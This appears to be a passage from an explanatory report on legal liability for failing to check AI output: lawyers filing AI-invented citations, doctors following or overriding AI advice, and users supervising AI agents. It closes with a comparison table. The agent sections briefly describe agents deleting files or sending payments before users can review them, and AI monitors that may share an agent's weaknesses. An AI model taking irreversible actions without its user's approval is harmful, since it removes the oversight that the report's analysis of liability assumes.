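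In *A Typology of Typos*, Sobel, Liu and Park (2026) examined millions of filings from 2015 to 2025 and found no spike in invalid citations after generative AI arrived. Roughly 6% of citations were defective every year, including the years before ChatGPT. This does not prove that invented cases are rare, because they are very hard to distinguish from human mistakes at that scale. If AI raised the share of defective citations from 6% to 6.1%, the increase would be easy to miss. Many of the human errors are also less harmful than invented cases, since a reader can often find the right case despite a wrong page number.

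Better data would require someone to check a random sample of filings and find out which ones involved AI. Garner, who writes about legal language for the *ABA Journal*, notes that no bar survey tracks how carefully lawyers check their citations. Lawyer Ex Machina's *How Do You Solve a Problem Like Hallucinations* (2026) proposes that courts report all AI-related sanctions to a central office, which would make C more accurate but would not reveal N or v. Another proposal is to require people to attach copies of the unpublished cases they cite. That seems more useful, because anyone looking for a case that does not exist will discover the problem, though the lawyers in *Mata* attached copies of fake cases.

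### Doctors and AI advice

A doctor can rarely look up whether AI advice is right, so the test in malpractice law is whether a reasonably competent doctor would have acted the same way in the circumstances. *Liability for AI Agents* (Herbosch, 2025) notes that using AI does not raise this standard, and that harm to a patient does not by itself prove negligence. A doctor is not automatically liable for following bad advice or for overriding good advice. But courts judge competence largely by what other doctors do, so a doctor who gives an unusual treatment because a system recommended it has more to explain.

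#### What mock jurors decide

Experiments suggest that jurors partly share this preference for ordinary practice. Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer (2021), in *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?*, gave 2,000 American adults one of four stories in which an AI system recommended either standard or unusual care, the doctor accepted or rejected the advice, and the patient was harmed. When the system recommended standard care, participants were less inclined to hold the doctor liable for accepting the advice than for rejecting it. When it recommended unusual care, rejecting the advice gave the doctor no similar protection. The researchers concluded that liability was unlikely to discourage doctors from using such tools.

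A later experiment by Bernstein and colleagues (2025) was less reassuring for doctors who disagree with AI. Mock jurors were more inclined to blame a radiologist for missing an abnormality if an AI system had flagged it, though this effect was weaker when they learned how often the system raised false alarms. In both experiments, people read short written accounts, whereas a real jury would hear expert witnesses from both sides. Most malpractice claims also never reach a jury.

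#### Too much checking, or no AI at all

A doctor may prefer not to have an AI tool, because a warning they dismissed can become evidence against them. Suppose a radiologist working alone misses 10 tumours in 10,000 scans, and each miss costs her $100,000 in expected liability, for a total of $1 million. With an AI tool she misses only 8, but 6 of these are tumours that the tool flagged and she dismissed as false alarms. If a dismissed warning raises the expected liability for a miss to $150,000, her total is 6 × $150,000 + 2 × $100,000 = $1.1 million. Using the tool therefore increases her expected liability by $100,000, even though she misses two fewer tumours.

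*Artificial Intelligence on Call* (Dai and Singh, 2025) models how liability affects a doctor's choice of whether to use AI in treating a patient. This approach matters for any duty to monitor because most models of monitoring begin after the user has adopted the system. A strict duty to investigate every warning may look efficient among doctors who use the tool, yet harm patients whose doctors stopped using it to avoid the duty.

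If the hospital requires the tool, the radiologist may instead order too many follow-up scans. Suppose a faint warning turns out to be a treatable tumour once in 2,000 cases, and finding it prevents $500,000 of harm. A follow-up scan is worth $250 on average, so if it costs $400, society loses an average of $150 per scan. But the radiologist orders it because the patient's health insurer pays for the scan, while she would face the lawsuit over a missed tumour. Fear of liability can therefore lead to excessive checking or to no use of AI at all, depending partly on who pays for the check and who chose the tool.

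#### When the doctor cannot overrule the system

The law professor Frank Pasquale, in Brookings' *When medical robots fail*, would make liability depend on whether a system assists a doctor or replaces one. For example, if software for ordering prescriptions wrongly warns that two drugs interact badly, he would let a harmed patient sue both the doctor and the developer for negligence. If the software blocks the prescription and the doctor cannot override it, he would hold the developer strictly liable. A duty to monitor would be pointless in the second case, because the doctor could see the error but not correct it.

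Pasquale also wants strict liability to slow automation that would erode doctors' skills. This aim supports his rule but is also a reason to be cautious about it, because a system that safely replaced doctors would face heavier liability than a worse one that only advised them.

Herbosch would ask more of doctors who understand their tools. If a system does something simple, such as classifying scans, and the developer has explained its limits thoroughly, he would hold the doctor to a standard close to strict liability for relying on it. The doctor is better placed than the patient to decide how far to trust the system, but much of the benefit from better diagnosis goes to patients, so a doctor who bore nearly all the risk might go back to reading scans without it. Herbosch suggests subsidies or compulsory insurance for the general problem of AI whose benefits go mainly to people other than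 the user.

Patients at least have an advantage over other victims in proving causation, because some American courts let them recover for a lost chance of a better outcome even if they would probably have been harmed anyway. Herbosch notes that courts apply this doctrine mainly to medical malpractice. A person injured by a badly supervised warehouse robot would usually have to meet the ordinary test and show that proper supervision would probably have prevented the injury.

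### Users of AI agents

An AI agent carries out many steps on its user's behalf, such as searching for flights, comparing them, and paying for one. Its user therefore has less time to check the AI's work than lawyers and doctors do. An unchecked citation does no harm until the lawyer files the brief, but an agent may send an email or delete a file before its user can check the action.

#### Negligent supervision

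Under the doctrine of negligent supervision, an employer who fails to take reasonable care in training and watching an employee can be liable if the employee harms someone. Gabison and Xian (2025), in *Inherent and emergent liability issues in LLM-based agentic systems*, apply this doctrine to users of AI agents. They also discuss negligent selection, which would cover a user who chose an unsuitable agent. If the user's agent recruits other agents for parts of the job and chooses badly, they think this is more likely to count as negligent supervision by the user than as negligent selection.

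How much supervision is reasonable depends on the risk. Gabison and Xian contrast an agent that books a holiday with one that draws up the plans for a public library, selects the materials and orders them. A mistake by the holiday agent might put someone in the wrong hotel for a night, whereas a mistake by the library agent might cause a roof to collapse. The library agent's user should at least have an engineer approve the plans before the agent orders anything.

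The analogy with employees has limits. An employer can be liable for an employee's negligence even after supervising well, a rule known as vicarious liability. Gabison and Xian assume that users control their agents closely enough for this rule to apply, but an AI agent is not a legal person and cannot be negligent in the ordinary sense. If courts refuse to extend the rule, a careful user will owe nothing for the harm the agent still causes, as under ordinary negligence. Gabison and Xian also doubt that users are always the cheapest cost avoiders, since they may be unable to recognise or correct a defect in the agent.

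#### Machine speed and scale

Kolt (2025) argues in *Governing AI Agents* that human monitoring alone cannot solve the problem. Employers usually manage people with a mix of pay, supervision and the threat of dismissal. Money does not motivate an agent, so pay and penalties have no obvious effect and users have to rely more on supervision. But supervising a capable agent is expensive if it works faster than people can follow, and some of its work is hard to judge at all. Kolt's example is a user who gives an agent $100,000 and tells it to make $1 million on a retail website. Even an experienced retailer might need months to find out whether one of the agent's decisions was sensible.

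Suppose an agent takes 2,000 actions a day and a person needs 30 seconds to review each one. Reviewing them all would take nearly 17 hours. If the agent waits for approval only before the 40 actions that are hard to undo, such as payments and deletions, the reviews take 20 minutes. The same reasoning supports checking unusual tasks over routine ones, and it answers part of Kolt's objection. Approving individual actions does not help when each one looks harmless and only the combination does damage.

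Kolt considers using other AI systems as monitors. They can match the agent's speed, but they may share its weaknesses, and people who trust them may watch even less. He adds that monitoring only identifies problems, so someone must still have the power to stop the agent. Human monitoring can still be useful, and Kolt claims only that it is inadequate alone.

The limited data on actual users support him. Experienced users of Claude Code approve fewer actions individually, and Anthropic's testers caught far fewer dangerous commands than its automated check did. Nobody seems to have published comparable figures across many companies' agents, or for agents that shop, negotiate or manage money. A court would therefore have little basis for deciding how often a reasonable user intervenes.

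*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He and colleagues, July 2026) followed 802 developers at a firm that had ordered them to double their output with AI. The number of pull requests (proposed code changes) per developer did double. The share that the firm later reversed did not rise, but a constant share of twice as many changes still means twice as many reversals. The count of reversals also leaves out faults that nobody noticed or thought serious enough to undo.

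#### What users owe to other people

Herbosch calls the users of agents "deployers" and finds that American law makes them liable only for negligence. They have no general duty to supervise an agent just because they use one. Their duty depends on their relationship with the person harmed, as a doctor's duty depends on having a patient. People must take reasonable care not to injure others physically, but they have no general duty to avoid causing purely financial loss.

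This leaves a large gap for software agents, which mostly work with money, messages and data. Suppose a user's agent floods a small shop with orders by mistake and then cancels them, costing the shop $5,000. Unless a contract between them covers the loss, or they have some other special relationship, the shop may recover nothing, even if the user could have prevented the loss by glancing at the screen. In that case, the user has no legal reason to check.

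Where a duty exists, Herbosch would require more supervision from users who know more about their agent's risks, up to the limit set by Hand's formula, which requires a precaution only when its burden is less than the expected harm it prevents. Manually verifying every output would prevent nearly all the harm, but it would also defeat most of the purpose of using an agent. Herbosch worries that the limit can undermine the aim of making users more responsible, but it is the right limit for monitoring itself. The weakness is that this rule, like any negligence rule, allows people to overuse agents.

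Basing the duty to monitor on what users know can also discourage them from looking for faults. A company that tests its agent must watch for any fault it discovers, but it can plead ignorance if it never tests. Courts could reduce this problem by asking what a reasonable user would have found out. Herbosch also suggests that keeping records of what an agent does may already be part of using it diligently, since users without records will struggle to show that they were careful.

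### How the three groups compare

| | Lawyers citing cases | Doctors using AI advice | Users of AI agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost of a check | A few minutes or less per case | From a second look to a biopsy | Small per action, but there may be thousands |
| Visibility of errors | High for invented cases, lower for misused ones | Often low | Varies, and some errors appear only in the final result |
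| Time to act | Usually hours or days before filing | From minutes to weeks | Often none, unless the agent waits for approval |
| Sanction | Usually modest fines, sometimes suspension | Malpractice damages, mostly paid by insurers | Unsettled, and perhaps nothing for financial loss |

The lawyer's duty is the easiest to justify, because an easy check catches nearly every invented case in time. But hundreds of lawyers have failed to do this check, which should lower expectations for duties to find subtler errors in less time. Heavier sanctions might help with lawyers, since the expected fine of $90 is less than the cost of checking a brief. They would help less with doctors, who often cannot see the error and may respond by ordering needless scans or abandoning the tool.

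How much time a user has to intervene depends partly on how the agent is designed. A developer can make an agent stop before a payment and show the user the amount, the recipient and the reason. The user's task is then less like watching a robot and more like checking a citation. It would be easier to call a user negligent for switching off that pause to save time than for failing to read 2,000 lines of activity.
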